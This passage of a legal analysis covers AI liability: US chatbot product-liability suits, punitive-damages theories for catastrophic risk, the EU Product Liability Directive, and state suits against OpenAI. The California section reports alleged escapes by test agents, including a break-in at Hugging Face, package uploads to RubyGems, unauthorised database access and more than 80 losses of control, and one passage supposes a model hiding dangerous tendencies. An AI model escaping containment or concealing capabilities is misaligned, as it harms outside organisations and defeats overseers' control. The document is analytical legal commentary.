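The largest group of suits against OpenAI is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, in California state court. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on February 3, coordinated 12 cases from four counties, including the Raines'. Coordination means that one judge handles the questions the cases share. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and has to prove its own injury.

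The people who asked for coordination say that ChatGPT's design injured or killed users. They object that it remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy, flatters users, prolongs conversations and is available at all hours. They also say that OpenAI neither tested it adequately nor warned of the danger. The Raines make seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, the parents' own loss, and the harm for which Adam could have sued had he lived. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

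Coordination would help the families by sparing their lawyers 12 separate fights over OpenAI's internal documents on GPT-4o, which could matter in many of the cases. But the Raines opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. One likely reason is that it would delay the Raines' case, which was among the first filed. Murphy's order set no trial date and halted all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. The halt covered any new challenge to the complaints and any motion to make the other side hand over evidence.

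In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the families, announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private suits and eight state suits against the company that week. Some suits allege more familiar physical harms. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Causation may be simpler to prove there than in a suicide case, because a doctor can testify about how much the delay worsened a blood clot.

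In November 2026, the San Francisco families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Garcia's case had settled, and none of the best-known suits had produced a verdict holding a chatbot maker liable for a death. Developers have faced costs, including legal fees and settlements, but how much liability they face under the design-defect tests is still uncertain. That uncertainty makes the liability easy to discount when a launch promises immediate revenue.

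### People who never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then killed himself. First County Bank, which manages her estate, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions, including the belief that his mother was part of a conspiracy against him. The suit is one of the 12 that Murphy coordinated.

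Adams had not agreed to any terms of use, and nobody can accuse her of misusing ChatGPT. Product liability also protects bystanders in many states, including California and Florida, so a car company can owe damages to a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes. The main obstacle for her estate is that her son decided to kill her. A crime by someone else can break the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable, so the estate will have to show that OpenAI should have expected its design to make some delusional users dangerous to others.

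Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Both suits concern the same conversations, but Soelberg's estate has to address his responsibility for killing his mother, while her estate can argue that his actions resulted from the defect. The California coordination does not cover federal cases, so different judges could reach different conclusions about the same product. In strict liability cases, juries in California state courts can consider safety features that a company added after an injury as evidence that the earlier design was defective, but federal rules generally exclude such evidence for that purpose.

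It is harder to decide whether a developer should have foreseen a mass shooting. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The answer may depend on what the conversations contained and whether OpenAI's systems had flagged them. A duty to report every violent fantasy would get many harmless users reported to the police, but a company that spots a specific plan and a likely target has much less excuse for doing nothing.

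A victim who can identify the dangerous user before the worst harm occurs may be able to get help sooner. In one suit by a stalking victim, a court ordered OpenAI to suspend the user's account, whereas damages could only have compensated her later. Such an order is easy for the company to obey and doesn't require a court to redesign ChatGPT. But it protects one person from one account, and only if she knows that a chatbot is involved.

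Women are also suing Elon Musk's AI company over fake sexual images of real people that its Grok chatbot generated. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the proposed class action or move it to Texas. The ruling decided only when and where the case would proceed. Causation should be simpler than in the suicide cases, because the image itself is the injury and Grok made it. The company could blame the users who requested the images, but it would struggle to describe Grok as a mere host for other people's pictures. A class action suits these claims because Grok may have harmed thousands of women in the same way.

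### Lawsuits and catastrophic risk

All these injuries are small enough for a large developer to pay for. But an AI model that helped someone start a pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, far more than any developer could pay. In Shavell's model, a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers strictly liable for harms from dangerous AI activities. If a company caused an accident it could pay for, and the accident revealed that the company had also risked a catastrophe it could not pay for, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or something close to it, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. He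 would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

Let *C* be the harm from a catastrophe, *c* its probability and *s* the probability of a smaller accident that exposes the same danger. If nobody could collect anything after the catastrophe, the punitive award after the smaller accident should be

*c* × *C* / *s*

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a related accident that does $50 million of damage. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. For the developer to expect to pay that much when it decides whether to release the model, the court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident. A rich developer could pay $10 billion, but not $1 trillion.

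In Shavell's view, liability gives a company a reason to act on what it knows about its own product. The proposal would extend this advantage to catastrophes, but US constitutional law is a serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. If a court limited it to nine times, the developer would pay $450 million in punitive damages after the accident. That would add only $45 million to the developer's expected costs, while the expected harm from a catastrophe is $1 billion. The Supreme Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant could have caused as well as the actual harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the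 lawsuit, and almost all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by creating a separate fine for the risk.

Judges and juries would also have to estimate *c*, the chance of something that has never happened. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the award is proportional to *c*. If a jury in the example accepted an estimate of 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. Regulators face the same uncertainty, but they can set a safety standard without assigning the risk an exact dollar value, and revise the standard as evidence accumulates.

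The approach also works only if smaller accidents come first. A model might hide a dangerous tendency until it could do enormous damage, leaving no earlier victims who could sue. Even after a smaller accident, the cheapest response may be to fix the minor fault and leave the larger danger alone. For instance, a filter that stops a model from deleting customers' files does little to stop it from helping a terrorist.

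In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung take a more modest view of liability. They think it can encourage care while legislators work out what to require, but that its limits make it a complement to regulation, not a replacement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worries more about how unpredictable lawsuits are. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers opt into oversight by licensed private bodies in return for protection from some injury suits.

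Ball's approach would give a careful company more certainty about what it has to do. It would also take a remedy away from people injured by a company that met the standard, and a weak standard could leave them worse off than they are now. Van der Merwe and his co-authors have the more convincing position on catastrophes. Weil's formula shows how large the payments would have to be to deter one, and American courts are unlikely to award nearly that much without new legislation. For deaths like Adam Raine's, a large developer could pay the damages, and the harder task is proving what the chatbot did.

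## Strict liability for software in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective software without showing that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 product liability directive that left it unclear whether software was a product.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until December 9, 2026, to bring theirs into force. The new rules cover only products that reach the market on or after that date, so at the start of December no court had applied them.

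### Which software the Directive covers

EU law treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the EU's legislators specifically mentioned AI systems. This settles much of the argument in Europe about whether a chatbot is a product, a question that Megan Garcia's case in Florida left without a final answer. The manufacturer is the company that develops the system, or one that puts its own name on a system someone else built.

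Information is not a product under the Directive, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is only information. It could cite *VI v. KRONE* (2021), a case under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot produces the advice by running. The legislators covered software partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". If courts accepted the developer's argument, the Directive would do little for people harmed by chatbots.

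Free and open-source software is exempt from strict liability if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the software's defects. A business that uses a university's free model in its product could therefore be the only party liable for the model's defects.

As first published, the Directive covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the old law covered those marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on December 9. The European Union corrected the wording to "after 8 December 2026" in May.

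An older product can come under the new rules if its manufacturer modifies it substantially. Product safety law sometimes defines what is substantial. Where it doesn't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. If an update in 2027 made a fitness app from 2025 start recommending drug doses, the app would probably count as a new product, but an update that only fixed its spelling would not make it one. Replacing the app's model with a more capable one is a harder case, because the company may have planned for such upgrades. A system that keeps learning can also modify itself substantially without an update.

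### Who can claim, and for what

Any injured person can claim, including someone who never used the product. If the person dies, the claim can pass to their heirs. A consumer organisation can sue on behalf of a group of injured people where national law allows it. A company can't claim for its own losses, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim.

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If a chatbot upset a user for an evening, the user would have no claim, but might have one if it caused depression that needed treatment. National law determines whether victims also receive money for pain and suffering.

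Owners can claim for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for work, but they cannot claim for damage to data they used even partly for work. If an AI agent ruins a freelancer's laptop that holds family photographs and client files, the freelancer can claim for the laptop and the photographs but not the client files. If a free backup of the photographs exists, there may be no loss to compensate. The old law made victims bear the first €500 of property damage, and the new one drops that threshold, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day.

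People cannot claim for financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for a flight because of Air Canada's chatbot, could not have used these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

### When a changing system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles California's consumer expectations test, but the Directive lists circumstances that a court must consider, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, any recall, and the product's ability to learn after its release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A warning can't by itself make an unsafe product safe, so a notice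 that a chatbot makes mistakes would not be a complete defence.

Courts normally judge a product as it was when it went on sale. They can also consider what happened later if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, as a developer does while it can still update its model. The developer can therefore be liable for a fault that an update introduced, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A better version is not in itself proof that the old one was defective, which matters because developers replace their models every few months.

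The legislators also thought that a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have predicted what its model would do.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but for an AI system, most of the evidence about the defect is in the company's files. Once the claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them, and it can require a company to present technical records in an understandable form. A defendant can also ask for evidence, such as the claimant's chat history.

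This is a large change in countries where parties traditionally hand over few documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that Belgium's government expects disclosure to go beyond its existing rules.

The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
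- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the claimant establishes a defect, and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume causation.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, so someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

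Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an assistant was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. The chance that both are true is 36%. If "likely" means more than 50%, which the Directive doesn't specify, the presumption could still let the claimant win. One reason to accept this result is that the company knows far more about its product and can produce evidence to change the judge's mind. Without the presumption, a court that required near-certainty would reject the claim even if the judge put each chance at 80%.

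### Defences

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that the defect resulted from obeying the law. It can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, unless the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control.

The state-of-the-art defence, also called the development risk defence, is likely to matter most for AI. The company must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, not just that the company didn't know about it. Developers often can't predict which question will produce a dangerous answer, but they know that models give confident wrong answers. The defence is therefore more plausible for a strange fault that no known test could have revealed than for a mistake that ordinary medical testing would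 have found. But a company that still controls the product may lose the defence if researchers later discover the fault.

An injured person whose own carelessness contributed to the harm can receive less compensation, or none. A company can't pay less because a third party also contributed, such as a hacker who exploited a security defect in its product.

Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

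No contract can exclude or cap the company's liability to the injured person under the Directive. A developer's standard terms can limit a consumer's claim to about $100, but that limit does not apply to a claim under the Directive. In the formula for a rushed release, easier proof and the ban on caps both raise *q*, the share of the harm that the company pays for.

### A health assistant's advice

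Suppose a German company, Salvia, launches a health assistant in 2027. It runs on a general-purpose model from Quill, an American developer. Ines tells the assistant that she takes the blood thinner warfarin and asks what to take for back pain. It recommends two weeks of high-dose ibuprofen, which is known to increase the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin. She ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach, and her treatment and lost pay come to €20,000.

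Salvia is liable as the manufacturer if the assistant was defective. Quill is also liable if its model counts as a component, was defective and made the assistant defective. Ines can then collect the full sum from either company. She has good reason to sue both, because the Directive's disclosure rules cover only evidence held by defendants.

| Issue | What Ines must show | How the companies can respond |
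|---|---|---|
| Damage | Her injury and its cost | Dispute the amount |
| Defect | That the assistant was unsafe, or facts that trigger a presumption | Rebut the presumption, or prove that nobody could have discovered the fault |
| Quill's model | That it was defective and made the assistant defective | Prove that Salvia's design or instructions caused the problem |
| Causation | That the advice led to the bleeding, or that such a defect typically causes it | Show that she would have bled anyway |
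| Her own conduct | Nothing | Show that she was careless |

Ines could use the saved conversation to make her claim plausible and then ask for both companies' tests on drug interactions. If Salvia refuses a court order to hand over its tests, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. She could also argue that the bad advice was an obvious malfunction, but a fluent wrong answer is less obvious than the legislators' example of an exploding bottle. A presumption could also arise if EU medical-device law applied to the assistant and Salvia had ignored a relevant safety requirement.

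Suppose the evidence shows that Salvia shortened each conversation to save money, so the model never received Ines's message that she took warfarin. Quill would have a good defence, because Salvia's design caused the problem. If the model received the message and recommended ibuprofen anyway, Quill's position would be much weaker. Quill could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect medical reliability from a general-purpose model, especially if it had told Salvia not to use the model for health advice.

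The ban on liability caps protects only injured people, so the contract between the companies can still limit what Salvia recovers from Quill after Ines has been paid. If 50 users suffer similar injuries, Salvia may owe €1 million. If it pays Quill €60,000 a year and Quill's terms cap claims at 12 months' fees, Salvia might recover only €60,000, even if the model caused the injuries. If Salvia goes bankrupt, Quill can't use that cap against the users.

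### Uneven national laws

Germany should be one of the easier places for Ines to bring her claim, because its law was ready on time. The Bundestag passed it on October 8, and it appeared in the official gazette on October 27, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had already adopted their laws when Reed Smith checked, less than four months before the deadline. That makes at least four of the 27 EU countries, and the number by early December may be higher, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were also on course to adopt theirs in the autumn.

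Other countries were late. Sweden's new act is due to apply only from January 1, 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria had published a draft, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on December 4. In its earlier count, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

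In a country that has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The person might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

Member states may not make the rules stricter or looser unless the Directive permits it, but their draft laws still differ. Finland rejects the state-of-the-art defence altogether, which the Directive allows because Finland already did so under the old law. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficult cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). This change could make the presumption easier to obtain. The Directive doesn't expressly permit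 the change, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is lawful. Jones Day found that Lithuania's draft left out the requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised.

Businesses worry about vague terms as well as national differences. Jones Day points out that the Directive doesn't define "plausibility" or "excessive difficulties", and that Sweden believes the presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance. The concern is reasonable, since two courts could treat the same evidence about the same model differently. But a precise rule written in 2024 might already be out of date for AI.

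### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive only provides compensation, so courts can't use it to fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. It also doesn't cover a business's own losses. The firm in the earlier example, whose AI agent deleted $5 million worth of records, would still depend on its contract and on national law.

The liability of companies like Quill is also unsettled. The Directive names AI systems but not the models inside them. Its definition of a component is broad enough to include a model, since it covers intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work. It is harder to decide when a general-purpose model is itself defective, because the same model might be safe enough for writing advertisements but dangerous for giving medical advice. Until courts decide this, suing the company whose name is on the product carries less legal risk, though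 that company often has less money to pay damages.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have filled some of these gaps. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The directive would have made it easier to sue over carelessness by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a claimant sued for damages. If the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI system's output.

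Companies and people with discrimination claims could also have used the rules the Commission withdrew. Those rules would have helped a rejected job applicant like Derek Mobley, for example, if a European employer's software had screened him out unfairly. But claimants would still have had to prove fault, which Ines doesn't have to do. For physical injuries, the surviving product liability rules are mostly stronger than the withdrawn ones.

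In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. That law regulates companies' conduct but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new act to cover testing and development as well. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told Jahangir (2026), for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when AI companies' experiments caused harm. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have used the product liability rules after OpenAI's models broke into its database. Even an injured individual would struggle, because the developer could argue that it had neither marketed the model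 nor put it into service in the EU. If a court agreed, the person would have to prove negligence under national law, without help from the Directive's presumptions.

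## Lawsuits brought on behalf of the public

A state attorney general can sue an AI company without being a shareholder or customer and without identifying anyone the company injured. The suit can concern an experiment on an unreleased model, which product liability rules mostly do not cover. By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI.

### Deception and public nuisance

Every US state bans deceptive business practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office explains in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI that a practice is deceptive under Florida law if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's courts consider a practice fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to show that a particular customer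 read the company's claim, believed it and lost money.

A published safety promise can become evidence against the company that made it. Suppose a developer says in its safety framework that it monitors every test around the clock, but its staff switch the monitoring off at weekends. Customers probably can't sue for breach of contract, because the promise isn't in their contracts. But an attorney general can compare the promise with the company's logs and sue over the difference, even if nothing went wrong. Vague promises carry less risk, because courts usually treat a line such as "we care deeply about safety" as puffery, meaning sales talk that no sensible person relies on. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to publish fewer promises that anyone could check.

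A company might reply that its statements about safety are part of a public debate, so the First Amendment protects them. Nike made this argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's statements to potential customers about its own operations are commercial speech, which the state can punish if it is false or misleading. Nike settled before any court decided whether its statements were false. An AI developer's public assurances about its own tests look similar, although the developer could argue that a technical report is not aimed at buyers.

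A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road safely. If a quarry's blasting throws rocks onto a highway, the state can ask a court to stop the blasting before a rock hits anyone. The court can also order the quarry to abate the nuisance, which means removing the hazard or paying for its removal.

Courts disagree about how far this idea extends to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it could poison children. The companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The court held that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product, partly because a manufacturer no longer controls a product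 after selling it.

A developer that runs a dangerous test controls the models, which are on its own computers, and can stop the test. A state therefore has a better nuisance claim over testing than over a chatbot that millions of people use at home.

### California's complaint over the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. California alleges that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI has said that the agents were looking for answers to their test questions, and that it learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI chose to run the tests and built the environment that was supposed to contain the agents, so it must still answer for what happened, whatever the agents' reasons.

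California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16. This was apparently the first state suit over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays BBC reporting. Iowa had included a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents in a broader suit in October, but Bonta's suit was entirely about the testing.

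In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The defendants are OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and 100 unnamed parties, which lets the state add people or companies later. According to Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, Attorney General Bonta treats the Foundation and the company it supervises as one throughout. The Foundation could object that it only oversaw the tests and did not run them. But it is responsible for overseeing safety, so that defence would invite questions about how well it did so.

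In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but never set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state says one of those organisations was RubyGems, a public software library, and that agents uploaded thousands of packages to it in May and June.

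If the state can prove that OpenAI missed these earlier signs, it will have good evidence for its argument that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI will find it harder to describe the attack as a freak result of new technology.

Bonta also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while it trains and tests models. This allegation is weaker than it sounds. Testers often have to do this, because they can't learn how dangerous a model could be if it refuses every dangerous request. The better question is whether OpenAI made its test environment secure enough for models without those safeguards.

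### More than 80 incidents

Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Rijo, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents.

Rijo points out that Bonta's press release calls the break-in one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", whereas the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. An agent that strays into a forgotten folder on OpenAI's own network might count the same as one that breaks into a hospital. But some of the incidents the state describes were serious, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

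The state says it can't give a fuller account because OpenAI won't provide one. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta served an investigative subpoena on September 30, when OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training the next day. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

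Suing is one way around this problem. Once a case is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. In Bovens's terms, the forum can now compel answers, when before it could only ask questions. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for withholding some material, such as trade secrets or security flaws that other organisations had not yet fixed. A judge can protect such material without letting the company alone decide what the state sees.

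### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the break-in, the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address misaligned activity, in which models act against their developer's instructions or goals. He said it had published detailed technical reports and independent ones, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting such behavior in agents. Pusateri added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and promote strong, practical safety standards for the whole industry.

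As Boone reports it, the reply doesn't dispute the number of incidents, but it conflicts with the state's account of the subpoenas. A company can hardly have both shared information constructively and stonewalled, unless it was open about some incidents and silent about others. The improvements Pusateri lists came after July. They could persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they don't answer the charge that OpenAI's earlier promises were misleading.

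No court had ruled on the allegations when EconoTimes reported on the suit. The state makes them "on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that the plaintiff doesn't know first-hand.

### What the state wants, and how a court would count

California seeks an injunction to change how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, and an order to abate the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up money it made from unlawful practices. A judge would probably decide all this without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to one in government suits under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties.

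The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. In an unrelated suit against Hyundai, the California Attorney General's Office described penalties under this law as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. A judge who finds a violation must impose a penalty, but can set it below $2,500 after considering factors such as how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much the defendant can afford.

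The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total depends mostly on what the judge counts. The table shows the maximum if both OpenAI defendants paid. The 10 million users in the last row are hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action the state counts in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
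| Each Californian user who saw a misleading safety claim | 10 million | $50 billion |

A $400,000 penalty would barely affect OpenAI. A judge could impose a much larger one without approaching $50 billion, which would be very hard to defend under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of two consumer laws, many of them individual brochures and instruction leaflets. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to about $344 million. An appeals court removed about $42 million for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said.

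In deception cases, courts often count violations by the number of messages a company sent or people it reached. California's deception claim could therefore bring larger penalties than its nuisance claim, which may matter more for the court order it could produce. Hugging Face would get none of the penalties and would have to sue separately for its own losses. But penalties can raise *q* in the formula for a rushed release even when the victims never sue.

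### Children and the marketing of ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, accusing it of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it knew otherwise. The state quotes several advertising claims, including one that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". It also cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and it objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that the chatbot makes mistakes.

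Four of Florida's ten claims fall under its consumer protection law and cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, along with the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The other six claims are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

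Florida also named Sam Altman as a defendant in nine of the ten claims. It alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. An executive who might have to pay personally has a much stronger reason to listen to the safety staff than one whose company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. But the state would have to prove what Altman himself did, which is harder than proving what OpenAI did as a whole.

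Florida can win its deception claims without proving that ChatGPT injured anyone, which is one of the hardest things to prove in private injury suits. To win damages, the Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death, but Florida can win a penalty for a misleading advertisement by showing that it was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. Florida's negligence and product claims don't have this advantage. Its nuisance claim resembles the one that failed in Oklahoma, because it is about a lawful product in customers' hands, although Florida's courts don't have to follow Oklahoma's.

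On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. The states' main accusation is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, as examples of misleading reassurance. The harms they describe range from encouragement of suicide to bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Montana adds claims under its own privacy law.

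OpenAI must now defend similar claims in the courts of nine states, including Florida, and those courts could reach different conclusions. A judge in Idaho might accept an age check that a judge in Iowa finds inadequate. OpenAI could build a different ChatGPT for each state, but following the strictest order everywhere would probably be cheaper. A single state can therefore make the product better or worse for users elsewhere.

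States have also begun to sue other chatbot makers. Kentucky accused Character.AI of misleading parents and children about the safety of its app and asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Character.AI's later bankruptcy could make it hard for the state to collect any money it wins.

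### The Meta settlement as a model

Many of the October claims are similar to ones that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled in August 2026. States had accused Meta of misleading the public about how its apps affect teenagers. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may have made the attorneys general more eager to bring cases against technology companies.

The settlement doesn't bind OpenAI or decide whether any legal theory was right. The states did win a useful ruling earlier in the Meta litigation, in October 2024, when federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let much of their deception case proceed. She also held that Section 230 blocked claims about some of the apps' features, but Section 230 is probably a weaker defence for OpenAI.

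Settlements are a useful model for remedies because a company can agree to terms that a judge might hesitate to impose. The best-known example is the 1998 agreement between 46 states and the largest cigarette makers. The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years, stopped using cartoons in advertisements and opened millions of internal documents to the public. A similar agreement with an AI developer could require the company to allow outside checks on its tests and publish every serious incident. Such terms are easier to write for children's safety on social media, because states can list the features they want changed. Nobody yet knows exactly what it takes to contain a model that is good at hacking, so an agreement about testing would need regular revision.

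### The Federal Trade Commission

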